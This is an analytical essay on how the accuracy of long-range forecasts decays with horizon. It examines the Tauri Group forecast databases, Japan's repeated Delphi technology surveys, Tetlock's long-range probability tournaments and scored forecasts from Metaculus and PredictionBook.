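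Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat the forecasts as independent. In one document, NASA forecast both that imaging devices on satellites would be able to return at least 10 trillion bits a day in 2000 and that at least one satellite would return 10 trillion bits a day that year. No satellite reached that rate, so the database counts two misses.

The variance in hit rates across the 16 documents is about three times what luck alone would produce if every forecast had the same chance of success. A rough correction for this widens all the margins of error by about 70 per cent. The change in hit rate between horizons of ten years and more than 20 years could then be anything from a fall of over 20 percentage points to a rise of over 25, so finding no decline in this sample is weak evidence that there was none.

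### How a widening window hides decay

The 30 per cent window grows from a year and a half either way for a five-year forecast to nine years either way for a 30-year forecast. If timing errors followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was always 30 per cent of the horizon, about 68 per cent of forecasts would be hits at any horizon. Under the same assumption, a fixed window of three years either way would give a hit rate of 95 per cent at five years and 26 per cent at 30.

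The rule is very strict for short-range forecasts. It allows a two-year forecast an error of about seven months either way, so when the records give only the year of an event, the forecast has to name exactly the right year. This may partly explain why forecasts of one to five years apparently did no better than those of six to ten.

Timing errors avoid this problem because they don't depend on the window, and in the 2018 study they were larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. Among events that happened, Mullins found that, compared with forecasts of more than 20 years, ten-year forecasts missed by 3.3 years less on average and forecasts of 11 to 20 years by 1.5 years less. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are in the direction we would expect if accuracy decays.

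These averages cover only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because the other 187 had no date of fulfilment. The same gap affects the firm's finding, reported in both the 2013 paper and the 2018 study, that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This finding holds only for events that happened. Most of the other 187 forecasts were about things that had not arrived by the time of the check, though a few said that some situation would stay the same. When the forecasts of things that had not arrived are included, the forecasters were too optimistic overall.

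### Comparing horizons means comparing documents

The hit rates of individual documents in the 2018 study differ far more than the hit rates of different horizons. These are the seven documents with more than 20 verified forecasts, apart from one US government report on the environment:

| Document | Main method | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* (1975) | Quantitative trends | 19 of 28 | 68% |
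| UN, urban and rural population (1969) | Quantitative trends | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976) | Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| UN, world economy to 2000 (1990) | Models | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967) | Scenarios | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* (1979) | Scenarios | 19 of 76 | 25% |
| Gordon and Helmer, RAND (1964) | Expert survey | 11 of 61 | 18% |

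(The study prints 16 per cent for Gordon and Helmer, but its own count of 11 hits in 61 comes to 18.)

*Outlook for Space* and the RAND survey differ in almost every way that might matter. For *Outlook for Space*, people working on a technology projected measurable quantities in their own field, such as data rates. For the RAND survey, experts answered questions about subjects as broad as weather forecasting, immunisation and automation. The RAND survey also looked further ahead on average, but it is impossible to tell from these two documents how much of the 50-point gap was due to the longer horizon.

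Most of the documents were about the year 2000, so a forecast's horizon depends largely on when its document came out. The UN's 1990 report on the world economy supplied 38 verified forecasts. If they were all ten-year forecasts, as the report's title suggests, they make up four-fifths of the ten-year group. Any difference between that group and the longer-range forecasts would then mostly be a difference between one set of UN economists and the other forecasters.

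Mixing documents like this can completely hide decay in accuracy. For example, a good method might score 60 per cent at ten years and 45 per cent at 25, while a poor one scores 30 and 15. If the good method supplies a fifth of the ten-year forecasts and 70 per cent of the 25-year ones, the pooled hit rate will be 36 per cent at both horizons, although each method has lost 15 points. With the proportions reversed, the pooled figures would exaggerate the decay. This exaggeration could have occurred in the earlier studies, where quantitative methods did best, if forecasters mostly used those methods for near dates.

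Looking at a single subject would reduce the problem. The 2018 study's technology forecasts had a hit rate of 37 per cent (47 of 128), but its tables don't divide them by horizon. Readers could do so using the spreadsheet of individual forecasts published with the study, although most of the cases would probably come from two NASA documents and the RAND survey.

Mullins looked for combinations of attributes that would predict a forecast's timing error and found none. But she accepted a model only if it explained at least 80 per cent of the variation, which is a very high threshold for anything involving human judgment. A forecast's horizon could have a substantial effect on its timing error and still explain far less of the variation than that.

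Differences between documents also cast doubt on a popular conclusion from the 2013 paper, that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Fye and colleagues drew this conclusion because expert judgment had the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods did best on timing. In the 2018 study, experts did worst on both. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical analysis had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. But nearly all of those expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, so the result reflects that survey more than experts in general.

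### Better or worse than a random guess

Mullins built her random-guess baseline on a span of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in her trimmed sample (36 years) and the largest timing error (23 years). A guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, averaged over all horizons from one to 36 years.

The 2013 paper made a similar comparison. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophical paper about whether we can predict the far future well enough to act on it, quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". A hit rate of 14 per cent would be below the guesser's 21 per cent, but the baseline gives the guesser an advantage. It assumes that every event will happen at some point in the 59 years, whereas only 56 per cent of the events in the 2018 analysis had happened. If the guesser faced the same events, the 21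 per cent success rate would fall to about 12, so a forecaster who got 14 per cent right would be doing slightly better than chance.

The 2018 study concluded the opposite, that all seven forecasting methods beat a random guess, but its test could not show this. It checked whether each method's hit rate was significantly below the 21 per cent benchmark, and counted the method as better than a guess if it was not. Expert judgment passed with a hit rate of 17 per cent. It fails the same test in an appendix that includes the outliers and counts 9 hits in 61.

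Using one average baseline for all horizons also makes the longest forecasts look too good. As the first table shows, the ten-year forecasts beat chance by 22 points. Forecasts of more than 20 years beat it by at most 13 points, and possibly not at all, depending on how long they were. Lowering the baseline to allow for events that never happened makes this decline smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

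Muehlhauser doubts the baselines, but his more basic objection, in the notes to his Open Philanthropy article, is that the 2018 study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. Many of the forecasts made no such claim. One from 1975 correctly described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations had had those antennas since 1972, so the analysts recorded a miss with a timing error of 13 years.

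Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The real figure was 58.5 per cent. The forecast failed because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985, just outside the window, though most people would call the 1990 result a near miss. When a quantity changes slowly, a small error in its level can mean an error of many years in timing.

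Some forecasts don't predict when something will happen, so they can't be early or late. The database includes a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another that the world would have fewer than seven billion people that year. Many forecasts like these got a timing error of zero, which makes the averages look better than they should. The fusion forecast is also negative, although Mullins writes that her data contain no negative forecasts.

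The twelve outliers she removed from the statistical analysis show how often the timing interpretation went wrong. All had timing errors of more than 23 years, but only three of the events happened later than forecast. Five had already happened when the forecast was made. For instance, the RAND experts expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The analysts matched this with the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and although they suspected they had misunderstood the forecast, it still entered the database with an error of 42 years.

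Including forecasts that nothing will change makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, while treating a correct description as a badly timed event makes them look less accurate. The net effect on the decay in accuracy is unclear because it depends on how common each kind of forecast was at each horizon.

### Why 14 per cent and 76 per cent can both be right

The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored averaged 76 per cent at horizons of 20 to 29 years, while the 2013 paper's figure for long forecasts is 14 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked whether a system was ready *by* 2020 and gave partial credit. The Tauri Group took "by the year 2020" to mean in 2020, give or take the tolerance window, and counted an event that came too early as a miss.

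A hypothetical example uses three forecasts made in 1995 about what would exist by 2020. Their horizon is 25 years, so the window opens in mid-2012.

| Invented forecast | What happened | Readiness by 2020 | 30 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-launched drone will follow a moving vehicle | First tested in 2006 | 1 | Miss |
| A robot will carry a squad's equipment | First sold in 2016 | 1 | Hit |
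| A laser will destroy shells 10 km away | Prototype reached 5 km by 2020 | 0.5 | Miss |

The forecaster scores 83 per cent under the first rule and 33 per cent under the second. Someone deciding in 1995 which research to fund might reasonably prefer the first score, since all three forecasts anticipated a real development, but the second would be more useful for deciding when to replace existing equipment.

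Different scoring rules probably don't explain the whole gap between 76 per cent and 14 per cent. To do so, they would have to remove more than four-fifths of the credit in the military study. Partial marks can't account for that much, because 73 per cent of the statements scored above a half. Most of the successful systems would therefore have had to arrive before the window opened, which seems unlikely. The choice of forecasts and the leniency of the graders must explain some of the gap.

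The two Tauri Group samples also gave different results, even though the later study was modelled on the earlier one. Forecasts of more than ten years had a hit rate of 14 per cent in the first and about 35 per cent in the second. Technology forecasts alone had a hit rate of 37 per cent in the 2018 study, so its wider range of subjects does not explain the difference. The selection of documents may explain it. Muehlhauser chose them for the 2018 study, and according to his Open Philanthropy notes, he looked for authors who had put in substantial effort, were writing for a serious audience and seemed aware of how difficult long-range forecasting is. If that explains the difference, careful long-range forecasts are considerably better than typical ones. But the 2018 sample also contains forecasts that could hardly fail, and nobody has rescored both samples without such forecasts.

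### Can accuracy have a half-life?

A half-life would be a convenient summary of how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. It is the number of extra years of horizon that cuts the hit rate in half. If accuracy falls by the same proportion every year, the half-life can be calculated from any two hit rates as *d* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), where *p*₁ is the hit rate at the shorter horizon, *p*₂ is the hit rate at the longer one, and *d* is the number of years between the two horizons.

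The figures attributed to the 2013 paper are for bands of years, so each band needs a typical horizon. Eight years is the obvious choice for the band from six to ten. The band above ten has no upper limit, so its typical forecast might be for 15 or 25 years ahead. For the 2018 study, the table below uses horizons of 10 and 25 years. The table's last two rows apply the formula to the lead over a random guess instead of the hit rate.

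| Figures used | Half-life |
|---|---|
| 2013: 38% at 3 years, 39% at 8 | None, because accuracy did not fall |
| 2013: 39% at 8 years, 14% at 15 | 5 years |
| 2013: 39% at 8 years, 14% at 25 | 12 years |
| 2018: 34% at 10 years, 36% at 25 | None, because accuracy did not fall |
| 2018: lead over a random guess | 12 years |
| 2018: the same, if only 56% of events ever happen | 39 years |

The 2013 figures don't fit the formula's assumption of steady decay, since they show no fall in the first decade and a steep one afterwards. The 2018 data may show no decay at all, depending on how one allows for luck. Sampling error adds uncertainty, but it can't explain the difference between the two studies. The steepest fall in the 2018 hit rate within the simple margins of error would mean a half-life of about 28 years. Using wider margins to account for forecasts from the same document would reduce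 that to about 15 years, which is still longer than any half-life calculated from the 2013 figures.

The choice of half-life and starting hit rate makes a large difference over the time spans people care about. If the hit rate is 14 per cent for forecasts 15 years ahead and halves with every further five years, it is about 2 per cent for forecasts 30 years ahead. If it is 34 per cent at ten years and halves every 28 years, it is about 21 per cent at 30 years.

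## Expert surveys repeated over fifty years

Pooled databases mix forecasts from different documents, which can hide decay in accuracy. Repeated expert surveys avoid much of this mixing. Many use the Delphi method, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND applied to long-range forecasting in 1964. Their survey is the one that did badly in Mullins's database.

Delphi respondents say when they expect each development to happen, and they can change their answers after seeing a summary of the first round. The published forecast is the median year, and the summary also shows the range covering the middle half of the answers (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or back down in public.

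Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second round of a recent Japanese survey moved the median for only about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later. It also narrowed the range for about half of the topics, to around five years. A narrow range shows that the experts agree, but they may still be wrong about the date.

In 1970 Robert Ament compared Gordon and Helmer's results with those of a 1969 repeat, but after five years he could check only the forecasts with the earliest dates against events. Japan's government has run its survey long enough to check many more forecasts.

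### Seventy per cent or ten per cent

The Japanese survey began in 1971. It takes place roughly every five years and covers about the next 30 years. The first survey had 644 topics and drew about 2,500 responses. By 1992 the number of topics had grown to 1,149. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the survey since 1992, has panels of experts mark each old topic as fully realised, partly realised or unrealised.

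In *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), NISTEP reported that about 70 per cent of the topics from the first five surveys had come true in some form. In *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) again reported about 70 per cent, from a newer assessment of 1,596 topics. Most of these came from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, but 147 were topics from 1992 that earlier judges had rated unrealised.

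The 70 per cent figure depends heavily on counting partly realised topics. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study of realisation rates by the same institute, charts how much of each of the first five surveys had been realised about 20 years later. The table uses the study's figures, with one correction, and adds a column that counts a partly realised topic as half a success.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | At least partly | With half credit |
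|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| 1976 | 21% | 42% | 63% | 42% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 71% | 46% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 71% | 44% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 68% | 39% |

The correction concerns the 1976 survey, for which the chart shows 63 per cent of topics partly realised. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) counted 114 of the 549 topics (21 per cent) as fully realised and 232 (42 per cent) as partly realised, so the chart's 63 per cent is the total for both categories.

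The Japanese experts' forecasts became much less accurate if only full realisation counts, but stayed about as accurate or improved slightly if partial realisation gets full credit. Other counts differ by a few points. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) gives 69, 68, 73 and 66 per cent for the first four surveys, with credit for partial realisation.

NISTEP's standard for partial success was lenient. Its judges could mark a topic as partly realised if one of its several parts had happened, if some of what it required had happened, or if its wording was too vague to settle the matter. NISTEP counts "external fertilization, ectogenesis, or artificial womb" as having come true early, because experts in 1971 had not expected it before 2001. Doctors were routinely fertilising eggs outside the body by 1996, but nobody had grown a baby in an artificial womb. Another early success was technology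 for translating English documents, which experts had expected in 1999. The topic as NISTEP prints it does not say how good the translation had to be.

### Why full realisation fell

The judges checked every survey after about the same length of time, so something other than accuracy decay must explain the fall from 28 to 10 per cent between 1971 and 1992.

The topics may have become harder, but this would explain only part of the fall. The Institute for Future Engineering found that topics with near dates made up 24 per cent of the 1971 survey and only 2 per cent of the 1992 one. Suppose that 45 per cent of the near-dated topics from 1971 were fully realised, which is the rate NISTEP later found for the topics with the earliest dates. The other topics would then need a rate of about 23 per cent to produce the overall rate of 28 per cent. With the 1992 mix of dates, the overall rate would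 still be about 23 per cent. Harder topics also don't explain why the 1976 survey had a lower rate of full realisation than the 1971 survey, because the 1976 survey had more near-dated topics.

The institute also points to the share of topics about widespread use, which grew from 19 per cent in 1971 to 31 per cent in 1982. Adoption depends on social conditions, and judges often marked these topics as partly realised because they were hard to assess. But their share then fell to 27 per cent by 1992, while the rate of full realisation halved.

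The share of topics left unrealised fell from 36 per cent for the 1971 survey to 32 per cent for the 1992 survey, and was 29 per cent for the two surveys just before the 1992 one. Slower technical progress should have raised that share. Progress could still have slowed if judges became more generous with partial marks, but nothing else in the figures suggests a slowdown.

Stricter marking is harder to rule out. New judges who reassessed the 1971 survey in 1996 put full realisation at 26 per cent, whereas earlier judges had put it at 28. Technologies rarely stop existing, so the judges must have applied different standards or marked a different set of topics. The two-point difference is small compared with the 18-point fall, but no single panel seems to have marked all five surveys by what had been realised 20 years after each one.

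The wording of the topics probably mattered too. Yokoo's examples from 1992 include large amorphous solar cells with an efficiency above 20 per cent, and lithography below 10 nanometres using a particular light source. When a topic sets several conditions, a technology can easily meet some and miss others. That would move topics from "fully" to "partly" without changing the total much, which is the pattern in the table.

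### Accuracy by forecast date

To measure how accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead, we need to compare forecasts for near and distant dates within the same survey. NISTEP did this for the 1971 and 1976 surveys, using the state of each topic in 1996. The table leaves out topics forecast for after 1995 because most of their dates had not yet arrived.

| Forecast date | Horizon from 1971 | Fully | At least partly | Horizon from 1976 | Fully | At least partly |
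|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1980 | Up to 9 years | 45% | 86% | – | – | – |
| 1981–85 | 10–14 years | 37% | 76% | Up to 9 years | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–90 | 15–19 years | 20% | 59% | 10–14 years | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–95 | 20–24 years | 9% | 35% | 15–19 years | 16% | 54% |

(The 40 and 87 per cent rest on only 15 topics, and include any dated before 1981.)

Both surveys show a steep fall, but distance is not the only cause. The judges asked only whether a topic had come true by 1996, even if it was late. A topic dated 1983 therefore had 13 extra years to come true, while one dated 1993 had three.

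Comparing the two surveys helps to separate these effects. Topics forecast for 1986–90 had the same time to arrive late in both surveys, but the 1976 experts were five years closer to the date. Of their topics, 71 per cent at least partly came true, on time or late, against 59 per cent of those from 1971. Among topics forecast 10 to 14 years ahead, those from 1971 had five more years to arrive late, and 76 per cent at least partly came true, against 71 per cent of those from 1976.

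The rate for the 1971 survey first drops from 76 to 59 per cent. About 12 of those 17 points go with greater distance and 5 with having less time to come true late. In the next drop, from 59 to 35 per cent, distance accounts for 19 of the 24 points. For full realisation, distance accounts for 8 of the 17 points in the first drop and 7 of the 11 in the second.

This calculation assumes that the topics in the two surveys were equally hard, which they probably weren't. The 1976 survey came soon after the oil crisis and contained many topics about alternative fuels and nuclear power, some of which failed when oil prices settled or the public objected. If its topics were harder overall, the real effect of distance is larger than calculated. The differences of 12 and 19 points also have sampling margins of error of about 9 and 13 points, and the differences in full realisation are about as large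 as their margins.

Applying the half-life formula to these pairs gives half-lives of 6 to 19 years. With partial credit, accuracy halves every 19 years for topics dated 1986–90 and every 8 years for those dated 1991–95. Counting only full realisation, it halves every 10 and 6 years respectively. This range overlaps with the estimates from the pooled databases, but it deserves more weight because the format, judges and target dates are the same on both sides of each comparison.

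The experts of 1971 gave later dates to topics they thought were harder, but those dates were still too early. If they had allowed enough time for the difficulty, their forecasts should have been as accurate for hard topics as for easy ones.

There is little evidence on the accuracy of Delphi surveys over longer periods. Parente and Anderson-Parente reported in 2011 that 13 of 18 predictions about mental health (72 per cent) had proved right after 30 years. With so few predictions, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The survey also covered only one horizon, so it can't show how much better the same experts would have done at 10 years.

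### Were the experts too optimistic?

Median dates give a rough test of optimism, because about half the topics should come true by their dates if each has an even chance of doing so. Of the topics that experts in 1971 dated to 1991–95, 9 per cent had fully come true by 1996 and 35 per cent had at least partly come true, so these forecasts were clearly too optimistic. For topics 10 to 14 years away, the result depends on whether those that partly came true are counted. Of those from 1971, 37 per cent had fully come true, even with more than a decade of extra time, but 76 per cent had at least partly come true.

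Brandes's 2009 assessment of the British foresight programme found that experts had been too optimistic about near dates. Japanese experts did best on near dates, but this may be because the judges waited so long to assess their forecasts. A technology that experts expected in 1980 but arrived in 1992 counts as a success in the Japanese figures but would have counted as a failure in a 1985 check. Brandes also raised the problem of strategic answers. An expert whose field relies on public money has a reason to tell the government that results are close.

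In repeated surveys, experts keep predicting some advances about the same number of years ahead. According to Yokoo, experts in every Japanese survey thought a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body was about 15 to 20 years away. In 1992 they expected it in 2007. In the ninth survey, which reported in 2010, they expected a drug to be developed by 2023 and to reach general clinical use by 2032.

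Experts were too pessimistic about other topics. In the longer Japanese version of her article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo reports that 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had expected after the 20-year check had already come true at least in part. In life science, experts in 1992 dated 46 topics to 2010 or later, and judges found 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

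Yokoo thinks the survey method is poor at anticipating breakthroughs because the median hides the minority of experts who foresee them. In early 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. Japanese experts had answered the sixth survey just before the announcement, and their median date for practical cloning of livestock from body cells was 2015. Experts in 1971 had given 2000 for a related topic, cloned laboratory animals. Yokoo warns against giving them much credit, because 2000 was at the far end of the survey's range. A date there meant little more than that about half the experts thought such cloning was possible in the long run.

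The full set of answers can contain a useful warning that the median date leaves out. In the 1971 survey, there were 72 topics that at least 30 per cent of respondents said would never happen. By 1996, 19 per cent of these had come true at least partly, compared with 58 per cent of all topics. In the 1976 survey there were 20 such topics, and the figures were 10 and 53 per cent. Many of these topics probably had late dates as well, so the doubters deserve credit for only part of the difference.

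### Which subjects did best

The ranking of fields also depends on whether partly realised topics are counted. By 1996, 34 per cent of the 1971 topics about information technology had fully come true, compared with 19 per cent of those about health. With partly realised topics included, the figures were 65 per cent for information technology and 82 per cent for health. Albright's finding that computing was easier to forecast than other fields therefore holds in Japan only when partly realised topics are excluded.

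Energy and transport did badly on either measure. In the 1971 survey, only a quarter of the topics in each field had come true even partly. Across all fields, NISTEP's panels most often blamed technical problems for failures, but cost mattered more in transport than elsewhere. Yokoo found that about 30 per cent of the unrealised communications topics from 1987 and 1992 had failed because another technology did the job. One was an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system. Experts expected it to connect almost every country by 2004, but other technologies connected them instead.

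Topics that experts considered important were more likely to come true, but again mostly only in part. NISTEP scored importance on a scale up to 100. Of the topics in the 1971 survey that scored above 90, 78 per cent had come true at least partly, compared with 32 per cent of those that scored below 40. The shares that had fully come true were closer, at 24 and 16 per cent. Important topics may attract more money and effort, which would produce partial results even where the original goal was too ambitious.

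### What the marking leaves out

Cuhls, who worked on German surveys modelled on the Japanese ones, thinks it is wrong to judge such surveys by how many of their forecasts came true, because they are meant to help a country choose its future. If a government reads a forecast and decides to stop funding the technology, the forecast fails even though the survey served its purpose. A forecast can also come true because a government acted on it. Cuhls writes that in 1972 ministries relied on the Delphi results when they signalled to companies that they should invest in the fax machine.

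This is a fair objection to grading the surveys by their hit rate. It matters less to someone deciding how far to trust a date, since a technology that a government has abandoned is as unavailable as one that didn't work. Deliberate abandonment also can't explain most of the failures if technical problems were by far the most common cause. And if official support made some forecasts come true, experts whose forecasts have no such influence should expect to do worse.

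The marking also leaves out technologies that nobody put on the list. The lists' coverage of artificial intelligence followed the fashions of the time. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all twelve surveys for topics that mention AI by name. They found 13 in the 1987 survey and 14 in the 1992 one. The number then fell with each survey, reaching zero in 2010, at the start of the current boom. There were 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

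## Probability forecasts scored over years and decades

A Delphi survey's median date doesn't show how sure each expert was, and judges have to decide whether a topic has partly come true. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by asking for probabilities on precisely worded questions. Philip Tetlock has collected such forecasts since the 1980s, some of them for 25 years ahead.

### Experts at one to five years

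In the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave probabilities for the futures of about 60 countries. Each expert answered about 17 questions on each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Typical questions were whether the ruling party would keep its majority, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Many questions had two deadlines, such as two years and five years, so the same experts forecast the same things over two time spans.

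Few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the book compares short-term forecasts, of one or two years, with long-term ones, mostly of three to five years (Muehlhauser got these definitions from Tetlock). The table converts the book's scores, which appear in the notes to Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy article, into percentages. It gives discrimination, Tetlock's name for resolution, as the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted, which would be zero for a random guesser.

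| Forecasts | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The experts in this research lost about a fifth of their discrimination when forecasting further ahead, and their calibration hardly changed. Non-experts lost less discrimination and became slightly better calibrated. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of the expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out", which is true but makes the fall sound larger than it was. A bigger problem is that the experts predicted only about a sixth of the variation in outcomes even one or two years ahead.

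If the typical horizons were a year and a half and four years, discrimination would halve every 7 years for experts and every 19 years for non-experts. The Japanese surveys gave half-lives of 6 to 19 years. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two studies measure accuracy differently and the differences in Tetlock's scores are small.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

By 2022, most of the project's 25-year forecasts had come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for two topics. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates (nearly all countries) was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verified test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions.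 They spent about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. Almost two-thirds of their answers were zero.

The table shows their Brier scores. The baseline gives every country the same probability, which is the share of events that happened by that deadline. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Specialists | Others |
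|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the baseline's. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than the others. Both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

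Brier scores can rise over longer periods even if forecasters know just as much about the distant future, because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, which leaves more to get wrong. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same team used a measure that doesn't depend on how many events happen. It is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to something that happened than to something that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Between 5 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the other forecasters' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75, losing almost a third of its lead over guessing.

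This decay is much slower than in most of the technology forecasts, but Tetlock and colleagues chose the subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted subjects in which 5 to 25 per cent of cases change over 25 years, and they call their questions a deliberately biased sample. The nuclear results depend on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and three of the nine border changes and secessions involved Ethiopia.

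Many of the nuclear questions were easy. Few people in 1988 thought Sweden would test a bomb, and every such country improves the average score. Tetlock and colleagues list the average 25-year forecast and its standard deviation for the main candidates, so each country's Brier score can be calculated as (average − outcome)² + (standard deviation)². On the five countries with the highest forecasts (India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq), specialists score about 0.19 and non-specialists about 0.28. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, so the non-specialists' good overall result came from the easy countries. The specialists did show skill on the hard ones, though they gave Iran a 52 per cent chance and it had not tested a bomb by 2022.

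Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know how to check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but Treisman offered it after the results were known. Nuclear weapons had also existed for over 40 years when the first group answered, so the group was forecasting who would acquire a known technology. That is probably easier than forecasting when someone will invent a new one.

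Tetlock and colleagues also extended their fitted curves beyond 25 years. After a little more than 50 years, the border forecasters would do no better than if they had answered 50 per cent to every question, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100 years. But answering 50 per cent is an easy baseline to beat when events are rare. Compared with the base rate, the border forecasters had already lost most of their advantage by 25 years.

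The study also shows a mistake that forecasters can check for without waiting decades. If a risk stays constant, someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance of happening within 5 years should give it 36 per cent within 10 years and 67 per cent within 25. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more raised their probabilities by less than this rule requires. The nuclear specialists came closest to following it.

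### The last year before a question closes

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had far more forecasts but much shorter horizons, mostly of one to six months. An unpublished report from the project, described in the Open Philanthropy notes, charts accuracy by the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days out, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Superforecasters, the participants with the best records, did substantially better than chance that far out, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always on the right side of 50 per cent.

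How far ahead forecasters can predict before their accuracy falls to chance therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the subject. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, though he says we can't know. Two points about a year apart or less are a weak basis for extrapolating to 10 or 20 years. The far end of the chart also includes only questions that were open for more than a year, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

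### Records with no visible decay

In some collections of scored forecasts, accuracy does not clearly decline as the horizon lengthens. Staff at Open Philanthropy attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, and Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon.

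Only 13 per cent of the predictions had horizons of four years or more, so they provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. The forecasts' resolution was also only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Staff usually wrote a prediction in seconds or minutes, and the same person normally decided later whether it had come true.

Two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, offer more data. On Metaculus, moderators settle the questions under written rules, while on PredictionBook any user can judge any question. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed over 40,000 forecasts from each site. The Metaculus data are the community's combined forecasts at different times, while the PredictionBook data are individual forecasts.

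Across all forecasts, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no relationship to its accuracy. The correlation between distance and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where more distant forecasts were slightly better. Questions that took longer to settle also had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, but there was no detectable relationship on Metaculus. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, however, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

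These data can't show how far ahead people can forecast. When niplav fitted curves to the Metaculus forecasts to estimate how far ahead they became as bad as guessing, one type of curve gave 3.6 years and another gave 75 days. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts on either site looked more than about a year ahead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with scorable forecasts made five years before the question was settled.

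Forecasts can also become more biased the further ahead they look, even if their Brier score stays flat. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that forecasters on both sites overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and that this bias seemed to grow with the length of the forecast.

### How the choice of questions hides decay

Open Philanthropy suggests that people avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. Someone might forecast next month's election and the world's population in 2040, but not an election in 2040. The long-range forecasts in a collection would then be about easier subjects than the short-range ones.

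In the invented example below, both kinds of question get harder by the same amount as the time horizon lengthens, but the average score stays the same because most of the five-year questions are about slow trends.

| Kind of question | Brier score at 1 year | Brier score at 5 years | Share of 1-year questions | Share of 5-year questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trends | 0.06 | 0.12 | 40% | 90% |
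| Elections and markets | 0.18 | 0.24 | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 0.132 | 0.132 | | |

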